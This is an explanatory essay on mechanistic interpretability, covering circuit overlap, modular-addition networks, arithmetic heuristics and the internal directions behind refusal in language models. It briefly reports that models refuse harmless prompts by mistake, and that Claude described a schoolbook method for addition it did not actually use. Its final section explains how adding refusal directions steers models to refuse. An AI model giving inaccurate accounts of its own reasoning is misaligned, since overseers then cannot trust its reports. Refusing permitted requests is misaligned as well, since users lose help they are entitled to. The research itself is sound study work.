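Results in Rai and colleagues' study count against treating even a large difference between two circuits as good evidence of two mechanisms. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an overlap of only 0.36, yet each works as well as the other on both kinds of sum. In the same model, the circuits for prompts about three people and for prompts with an extra sentence overlap more, at 0.47, but neither transfers fully. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction did have a lower median overlap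 (0.45) than the pairs that transferred both ways (0.54), but the difference is too small to settle a particular case.

Conversely, two prompts can use the same components in different ways. Gabriel Franco and colleagues, in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), traced a separate circuit for each prompt in indirect object identification. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that these circuits fell into families that matched the prompts' templates. An attention head that copies the right name could do the same job across templates while receiving quite different internal signals.

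We could count one mechanism here, since the head's role is constant, or several, since the signals differ. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another, so it is unclear how much the differences matter to the model's answers. But their result means that even perfect transfer between circuits would not show that the computations are the same in every detail, because identical connections could carry different signals.

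### When several explanations fit one network

Researchers might miscount the mechanisms in a network, but there may also be no unique answer to find. Méloux and colleagues show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that the field's own standards do not guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. In networks small enough to check every candidate, several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

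The networks in these experiments computed simple logical functions. One such function outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is on, but not both. It could also check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on, and output yes if either is true. The two methods always give the same output, so researchers have to look inside the network to see which it uses. They change an internal state and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used a given algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could pass this kind of test.

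Having several explanations that fit is different from having several causes. A house with faulty wiring and an unsafe stove has two possible causes of a fire. But when two explanations fit one network equally well, both may describe the same process, so the number of explanations that pass a test may not be the number of causes. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that this non-uniqueness persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but their evidence does not show whether those models contain several independent pathways or one pathway that the search can describe in several equally good ways.

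Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true division into parts, and they recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that researchers may need several models of one system for different purposes. This is a good answer when the explanations describe different levels, such as attention heads and the algorithm they carry out. It is less satisfying when two algorithms at the same level imply different results for a further intervention, because at most one of those results can occur.

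In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for what stays the same across levels and conditions. A circuit's algorithm may persist through training while the heads that implement it change. On this approach, researchers who find two circuits should ask whether a more abstract description covers both, much as Aristotle looked for a wider kind that included both vines and figs. If they find none, the more detailed description is the right one.

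Hu and colleagues also separate a component's causal relevance from its causal role. If ablating a component changes the behaviour, the component is relevant, but part of the change may come from how the rest of the system reacts. In their example, briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the region. The immediate effect partly reflects a disturbance in other circuits, so it exaggerates how much singing depends on that region.

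### Tests that count mechanisms

Since redundancy is the main source of confusion, the most useful experiments silence components both separately and together. Hu and colleagues describe one such experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to wait before moving. During the wait, activity in both halves of a region of the motor cortex predicted the coming movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover by the end of the wait. Each half could therefore maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would have suggested that the plan did not depend on that half.

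The same design would work for two sets of connections, A and B, in a network:

| How A and B are related | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one mechanism | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |
| Backups for each other | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Mechanisms for different prompts | Fails only on A's prompts | Fails only on B's prompts | Fails on all prompts |

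Real results will be less tidy, because backups often compensate only partly. Whether we call the two halves of the mouse's motor region one mechanism or two also depends partly on where we draw the boundary, as Craver argued about mechanisms in general, but that choice does not change what happens when both halves are silent.

For this kind of ablation, researchers need to know which prompts to compare. They usually choose variants in advance, and may miss the division that matters in the network. Rai and colleagues propose that, before averaging, researchers group the prompts by which connections matter for each one. In GPT-2, this sorted a mixture of indirect object identification and sequence completion into groups that each contained prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had shown no transfer in either direction, and in four of those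 pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them. Random grouping produced some division in two of the seven. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

However, the method does not yet count mechanisms. It split the two tasks in GPT-2 into seven groups. For variants of a single task, the automatic procedure set the number of groups too high, so the researchers chose the number themselves. The groups are best taken as proposals to check by transfer and ablation, which is how Rai and colleagues describe them.

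Transfer tests are more informative when researchers repeat the search several times, each on a new sample of the same kind of prompt, and keep the connections that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. They also recommend ablating everything outside the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every output of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In the Pythia models, this more lenient practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 0.22 to 0.85, so an incomplete circuit could look almost perfect.

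A model's mistakes can also provide evidence. Williams and colleagues suggest mapping where a model fails and looking for errors characteristic of a particular algorithm. Two mechanisms that give the same right answers may fail under different conditions, just as a flat battery stops the electronic thermostat but not the one with a metal strip. It may also be possible to compare mechanisms without first describing them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers an algorithm for doing this, which estimates whether two models share an interpretation, and demonstrates it on toy and pre-trained language models.

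Researchers could usefully combine these methods to study the change from names to letters, where circuits failed to transfer both ways in all three of Rai and colleagues' models. They could repeat the search on each kind of prompt, keep the connections that recur, and ablate first those found only with names, then those found only with letters. If each ablation harmed performance only on its own kind of prompt, the models would have separate mechanisms for "Mary" and "Person X". If ablating the connections common to both circuits also made the models fail on both kinds of prompt, while leaving their other abilities intact, the two mechanisms would also share a core.

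## Networks that reach the same answers by one rule or by many

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a single mechanism, because one rule gives every right answer. A network might learn that rule or collect shortcuts that each handle some of the sums. Researchers have reported both, and two teams have reached opposite conclusions about the same language model.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, totals wrap round as hours do on a clock, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping round at 113. The training data gave the answers for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the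 training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

The team then found that the network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. When k is 1, the numbers go round the circle once in order. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, and sums wrap around at 113 because a full turn leads back to the start.

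The network stores the coordinates of each point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), rather than the angle. To add b, it has to turn the point for a through the angle wb. This turn moves the point (1, 0) to (cos(wb), sin(wb)) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin(wb), cos(wb)). The point for a is cos(wa) times the first plus sin(wa) times the second, so its new coordinates are

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

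sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then scores every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise, but on a single circle some wrong answers come very close. The network therefore uses five main frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the totals look like this:

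| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 too high | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 too high | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

On the circle for frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high lands almost on the right one, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. The circles for the other frequencies separate the two. No wrong answer scores higher than the one 16 away, which gets about half the right answer's score.

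Ablation supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved them. The network has an explanatory core because its five circles follow one rule, differing only in k, and that rule explains why the network gets both 40 + 90 and 100 + 100 right.

The network first memorised the answers to its training pairs and only later worked them out by one rule, using the circles. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five frequencies during training and measured how much the network's answers to those pairs worsened. Early on, the removal hardly affected the answers, but later it made them worse. The intact network got the training pairs right throughout, so nobody could have detected the change from its answers to them.

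### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the clock. It requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention heads can do. The researchers trained similar networks to add with totals wrapping round at 59, but fixed the attention so that it could not do this multiplication. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but by a procedure the researchers call the pizza because it works inside the circle.

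A pizza network takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. By the standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction of half the total angle, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. To recover the full angle, the network can use absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. This doubles the angle and removes the ambiguity about direction. The final score for a candidate c is

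|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first makes the pizza less reliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 is opposite 8 and 3 is opposite 9. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't use the midpoint to distinguish a sum of 10 from a sum of 12. It overcomes this by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one are usually not opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 per cent of pairs, and three circles together did so for 91.4 per cent.

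Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the normal attention a network could use. As they increased it, the trained networks switched quite sharply from the pizza procedure to the clock procedure, though some may have used both, on different circles. Other procedures were also possible, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task placed the numbers on circles.

### One algorithm behind both

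McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 35 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The first remainder limits it to 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27 or 32, and the second limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 or 31, so the number must be 17.

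On their account, a neuron with a given frequency responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. The resemblance to the theorem is only approximate because 59 and 113 are prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

This applies Aristotle's method of widening the subject to networks, and it risks making the wider description nearly empty. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any neuron with a wave-shaped response fits their central theorem. Their account does make a prediction that could have failed, that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number at which totals wrap round. They confirmed it in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones without attention. But the account leaves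 out that the pizza has trouble with opposite pairs, which is the main practical difference between it and the clock.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much of the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later made the stronger claim that the clock, as originally described, does not arise in practice. They examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention. If a network has already added the angles, these signals should lie on the edge of a circle. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the signals filled a disc, as they did in the pizza network. The team found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks.

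This is good evidence that the two types of network begin in the same way, but it does not explain why their outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. The two types may therefore share an early step and differ later, in which case the explanation would have a shared core plus causes specific to each type.

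A mechanism can also look messy because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a mathematical tool that suits addition but not multiplication. In arithmetic that wraps round at 7, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 is then a matter of adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the same as the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

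Circles also appear in an image-generating model that learned modular addition from pictures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that the model has periodic features and combines them using the same trigonometric identities.

### Adding with many small rules

These networks learned only arithmetic, whereas language models learn it as a by-product of predicting text and so might be less likely to learn a single rule. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and analysed only those the models got right.

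Activation patching first identified which components mattered. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs in the middle and later layers produced the answer at that position. In the smaller Llama model, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 and needed only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each of those later layers.

They then plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. Many showed a recognisable pattern. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or fell within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such heuristic.

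The subtraction 226 − 68 shows how rules like these can together find an answer that none identifies alone. In this simplified version, each rule gives one vote to every answer it favours. The first rule is the real neuron's, and the other three are invented.

| Rule | 157 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even minus even is even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
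| A number ending in 6 minus one ending in 8 ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The right answer, 158, wins because only it satisfies every rule. In the model, the votes differ in strength and far more neurons take part.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the sums to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other sums. Several heuristics support each answer, so losing one often does no harm. When the researchers instead chose a sum and removed neurons from the heuristics that applied to it, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number from other heuristics.

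Sums the model got wrong had more heuristic neurons associated with them, on average, than sums it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. The neurons for the sums it got wrong gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Some failed to respond when they should have, like a rule for even numbers that misses 226.

These heuristics also developed differently from the rule in Nanda and colleagues' network. In Pythia, they were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage the team examined, about a sixth of the way through training. More of the heuristics found in the fully trained model appeared as training went on, but no other mechanism replaced them.

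### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) study two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the models use a version of the clock to add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J gets 80.5 per cent of these sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

The models represent a number by its size, along a straight line, and by its position on four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, meaning that counting up by that many steps leads back to the same point. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use that name for the whole arrangement.

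Adding 36 and 59 on the circles works like this:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total angle | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

With perfect precision, the circle with period 100 and a rough idea of the number's size would be enough to identify the number. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so noise is much less likely to change the last digit.

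To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its activity at that number with the activity the helix predicted for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activity and 6.13 when they used a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions but no assumption about shape. The helix did nearly as well as the real activity when the task was to subtract 23. It did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the model may represent numbers in other ways too.

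In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the end of the prompt. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The account is weakest on how the MLPs build that helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate the computation. They also accept that the models may combine the clock with other methods. The helix for the total mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

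### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this same sum, 36 + 59. They replaced the model's MLPs with a substitute built from more interpretable features and followed how these features influenced one another.

The model adds the numbers along two main paths. One estimates the size of the total, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is somewhere from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, so its account did not reveal the mechanism it had used.

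The two paths act together, like Mackie's match and oxygen, so a model that adds every pair of numbers this way has one mechanism with two parts. The features for last digits also appeared outside explicit sums, for example when the model had to predict the year of a journal from its volume number, which suggests that at least one part is general.

### The same computation at two levels

The findings about heuristics and about the helix may describe the same process at different levels of detail. Suppose a neuron in GPT-J responds only to strong signals, and the signal it receives from the circle with period 10 is strongest when the total ends in 5. A plot of its responses will then show the heuristic "the result ends in 5". A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 2 will appear to follow a rule about odd and even numbers, and one that takes input from both the circle with period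 100 and the straight line will appear to follow a rule about a range. Three familiar types of heuristic could therefore come from one representation of numbers.

Direct evidence supports some of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark picked out the 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons that mattered most for addition and modelled their inputs as waves with the helix's four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these waves preserved about three-quarters of the performance.

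The small networks show why a list of simple neurons does not rule out an algorithm. Of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 each respond almost entirely to one frequency. A researcher who plotted them one by one could describe each with a simple rule about which pairs of numbers activate it, and might report hundreds of heuristics. But they form a single algorithm because the neurons for each frequency jointly compute the sine and cosine of the total angle. Knowing this lets us predict what each neuron contributes to any sum, including sums we have not tried.

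In language models, the fit seems looser. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of the explanation. About 45 per cent of the most important neurons for each operation matter for that operation alone, and some rules fail on sums they should cover. The helix account can explain the first finding, since addition and subtraction could use the same helix through different neurons. The failures are harder to explain if all the rules come from one accurate source, although a noisy helix might cause some of these failures.

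A shared description counts as a core only if it describes at least part of the method. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the method it uses and from the parts that carry out the method. Any two systems that add correctly solve the same problem, even if one looks up every answer in a table, so describing the problem they share is not enough to reconcile the two accounts.

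A better test would be an intervention for which the accounts predict different effects, such as turning the first number by 36 degrees on the circle with period 10 and changing nothing else. If the model applies a single rule to the circles, this should raise the last digit of the answer by one for nearly all sums. If the model relies on loosely related heuristics, it should work for some sums and fail for others in no simple pattern.

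On present evidence, the most plausible view is that there is one core cause alongside more specific ones. The models share one way to represent numbers across sums, and it explains a good deal of what their neurons do. But many of the neurons that turn this representation into an answer cover only a limited range of cases, with gaps of their own. This conclusion applies only to models that were public by 2024 and that read a number such as 226 as one unit. Stronger models may differ, and a model that reads one digit at a time needs a further method to put the digits together.

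### Two networks that draw the same skull

Arithmetic has a known rule to compare a network against, but most tasks that networks perform have none. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), instead compares how pairs of small networks draw the same picture. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture.

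One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the site bred variations of the networks behind them. Over many generations this produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple, though nobody had set out to make them. Kumar and colleagues then used the standard training method to teach other networks to draw the same pictures. This method adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the error, and it produced pictures that looked almost identical to the originals.

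Each neuron inside such a network also produces a pattern over the whole picture, so the researchers could see what it contributed. The patterns in the bred skull network were orderly and built up the face from symmetric parts, while those in the trained network were a patchwork with little relation to the parts of a skull.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted several parts of the picture at once. The researchers call the bred network's representation unified and factored. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles what should be one piece of information in several unconnected places, and entangled, because things that should vary separately affect one another.

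The skull is symmetrical for a different reason in each network. In the bred network, both sides depend on the same internal pattern, so a change to that pattern alters both. In the trained network, the sides match because training fitted each one to the same target. That target is a common cause, but it is outside the network and stops acting on it when training ends, so either side can then change without the other.

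These results clearly show that networks can produce identical output from very different internal causes, but they are weaker evidence that standard training is responsible for the difference. The trained networks were trained only on the finished picture, so they had no incentive to represent how a skull can vary, whereas the bred networks descended from a long series of networks that produced different pictures. The experiment also involved only three pictures and very small networks. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the findings extend to large language models, but those models train on far more varied data.

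### Whether heuristics are all there is

Findings like these lead the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in her essay *LLMs and World Models* (2025), to doubt that language models have coherent internal models of the world. She suggests that they may rely on large bags of heuristics instead. The best support for this view comes from models that predict well without having learned the rule behind their data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best fitted its answers was not Newton's and differed between samples of planetary systems.

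Studies of models trained on the board game Othello offer evidence for both a shared cause and many separate rules. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of legal moves and found that it kept track of the board. When they edited its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Nikankin and colleagues cite later work which found that a model of this type relies on many separate heuristics. Both findings can be true, because many narrow rules may work out what is on each square, and the model may then use the resulting board to choose its moves. Explaining how the model represents the board would then involve many rules, even though that representation would be a common cause of many predictions.

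Modular addition is the clearest counterexample to the claim that networks never learn more than heuristics, but it does not show that language models usually learn more. Language models learn to handle most problems under far less favourable conditions. In the modular addition experiment, the training method penalised large weights, the task had one exact rule, and the network went through the same examples thousands of times. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not generalise without the penalty or something similar.

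The claim is also less informative than it sounds if we don't know which heuristics a model has. Unlike a bag of memorised sums, a bag of rules about last digits and ranges covers sums the model has never seen. Nikankin and colleagues place their finding between a robust algorithm and memorisation.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use such results to distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms features that connect the different appearances of one thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects those features in ways that match the facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and finds a compact circuit that links them, as the modular addition networks did.

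Beckmann and Queloz add that a model often runs several mechanisms for one task in parallel, and that its understanding therefore differs greatly from ours. This makes a simple "yes" or "no" to whether the model understands misleading. A model could contain a general circuit for addition and still get some sums right through narrower rules, so researchers who found the circuit still wouldn't know whether it or a narrower rule produced a given answer. To find out, they would have to disable each in turn on that sum.

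## Refusal and misbehaviour in language models: a shared feature or several

Researchers know which rule a network should follow when it adds numbers. For traits such as refusing requests or giving malicious advice, they have only a name for the behaviour, which may cover several effects. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the phone number of a character in a novel, and then for a real stranger's number. A well-trained model declines both requests, the first because no such number exists and the second because the stranger is entitled to privacy. The refusals may look alike but have different causes inside the model.

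In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, describe two findings from 2025 that complicate this claim. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that affect refusal, and Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal.

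### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses four existing sets of test prompts to define 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things a model can't do, such as transcribing a recording or recalling a childhood. Two concern requests that are incomplete or too ambiguous to answer. The last comes from a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

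The team studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families and Google's Gemma family. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the model's activations over 32 prompts that called for a refusal, and subtracted the average over 32 harmless prompts:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. These are some of the results for Gemma:

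| Kinds of refusal compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and ambiguous requests | 0.80 |
| General safety and hate speech | 0.70 |
| General safety and treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Chance variation in the prompts can't explain the low values. When the team recalculated the direction for one kind of refusal from new samples, the results had an average similarity of at least 0.95. The directions also fell into two broad groups, one for safety and policy and the other for requests the model can't carry out or understand.

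Middling values are harder to interpret than extreme ones, because for ten of the 11 kinds of refusal the harmless prompts came from one shared pool. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at the harmless corner is 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. The two kinds of refusal then seem to share half their direction, although they are no closer to each other than either is to the harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues report typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so most pairs are poor evidence for or against a common component.

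The team then added each direction to the models' activations and counted refusals on 200 prompts, half of which the unmodified model refused. When added strongly enough, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse roughly 90 per cent or more of the prompts, harmful or not. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

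This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because no direction can produce more than 100 per cent refusals. When the directions were added more weakly, Gemma refused 38 per cent of the harmless prompts with three of them but 82 per cent with the direction from unqualified advice. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate even at the strength the team chose to report. Adding a direction may also produce refusals without acting on their usual causes, because anything that makes an apology the most likely next words will produce a refusal.

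The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. In Gemma, all the refusals of harmful prompts cited the model's own limitations when the team added the direction for unsupported requests, while 88 per cent cited harm or ethics when they added the direction for crimes. The contrast was weaker in the other two models. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human mostly produced refusals about the model's limitations in Gemma but about safety in Qwen.

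### A shared core of features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of the common effect. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 candidate features in each layer. For each kind of refusal, the team listed the 1,000 features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. The team describes these as a reusable core, accompanied by a tail of features specific to one or a few kinds of refusal.

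The overlap is far too large to be due to chance, but lists of 1,000 may be too long. Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 features are active at a time in one of the layers. Many features near the bottom of each list may therefore hardly distinguish refusals from answers. If features that were never active filled the last places, every list could contain the same ones by default.

The top-ranked features are better evidence. Several recurred across the kinds of refusal, and others were specific to harassment, crime, or requests for pictures and sound. Adding a direction built from ten features also increased refusals, much more than ten random features did. But when GPT-4 labelled the features from the prompts that activated them most, its labels for a shared feature changed with the set of prompts. It labelled one feature as harmful public messages in one set and as requests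 for unsupported media in another.

From a further comparison, Joad and colleagues infer that the main direction reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, rather than simply refusal. Models sometimes refuse harmless prompts by mistake. If the direction represented refusal itself, these mistaken refusals should differ from ordinary answers in the same direction as justified refusals do. In Gemma, the two differences had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. This interpretation fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal.

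All three models are fairly small, and autoencoders were available for only two. The autoencoder analysis used a single position in the text, just before the reply begins. By then the model has read the whole request, so features that detect a reason to refuse are mixed with features that help produce the refusal.

### Lack of knowledge and concern for safety

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoided the problem of a shared comparison by giving each refusal its own control. They wrote questions in sets of four. In their worked example, the user asks for the phone number of a fictional character in one question and of a named resident of the user's building in another. The respective controls are requests for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

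They tested three models (Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2) and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse on both grounds. They kept only the sets for which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the controls, which left 213 sets on 20 topics. This filter makes the comparison clean but removes the borderline cases in which a model might behave differently.

The team calculated one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals by subtracting each refusal's own control from it. In the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. The two calculations shared no set of harmless prompts that could have inflated these figures. The controls might still have inflated them, since both controls in the worked example replace a person with an institution, and part of the shared direction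 could reflect that change.

Other evidence connects the shared part with refusal. In the Llama model with extra training, the shared part favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". Adding either direction also made the models with extra training refuse more of the harmless questions. The effect was strong in Llama but weak in Gemma.

Son and colleagues also split each direction, scaled to a length of 1, into a part common to both and a remainder at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These figures sound more impressive than the cosines, but they follow from them. If the cosine is c, the common part has length

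√((1 + c)/2)

When c = 0.79, this is about 0.95. Two directions at right angles (c = 0) would still have a common part of 0.71, so a large common part is not separate evidence for a core.

The most informative experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The team trained one probe to distinguish knowledge refusals from their controls and another to distinguish safety refusals from theirs, then tested each on the other kind of refusal, where guessing would be right half the time.

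| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge refusals | Accuracy on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 80–86% | 82–86% |

The safety probe works about equally well on both kinds of refusal, but the knowledge probe nearly fails on safety refusals. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, and again in one of them on a second set of 125 matched examples.

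Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge probe may have learned an easier cue. If an invented name leaves a distinctive trace in the activations, a probe can use that trace to separate nearly all the knowledge questions without using the shared component. The asymmetry would then result from how the probes learn, and the model itself might use the shared component equally for both kinds of refusal.

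### The order of events inside the model

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. They base this on a component specific to knowledge refusals, which stays close to zero through most of the network and becomes clear only in the last layers. In the final layer, the contrast between the two kinds of refusal also separates words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

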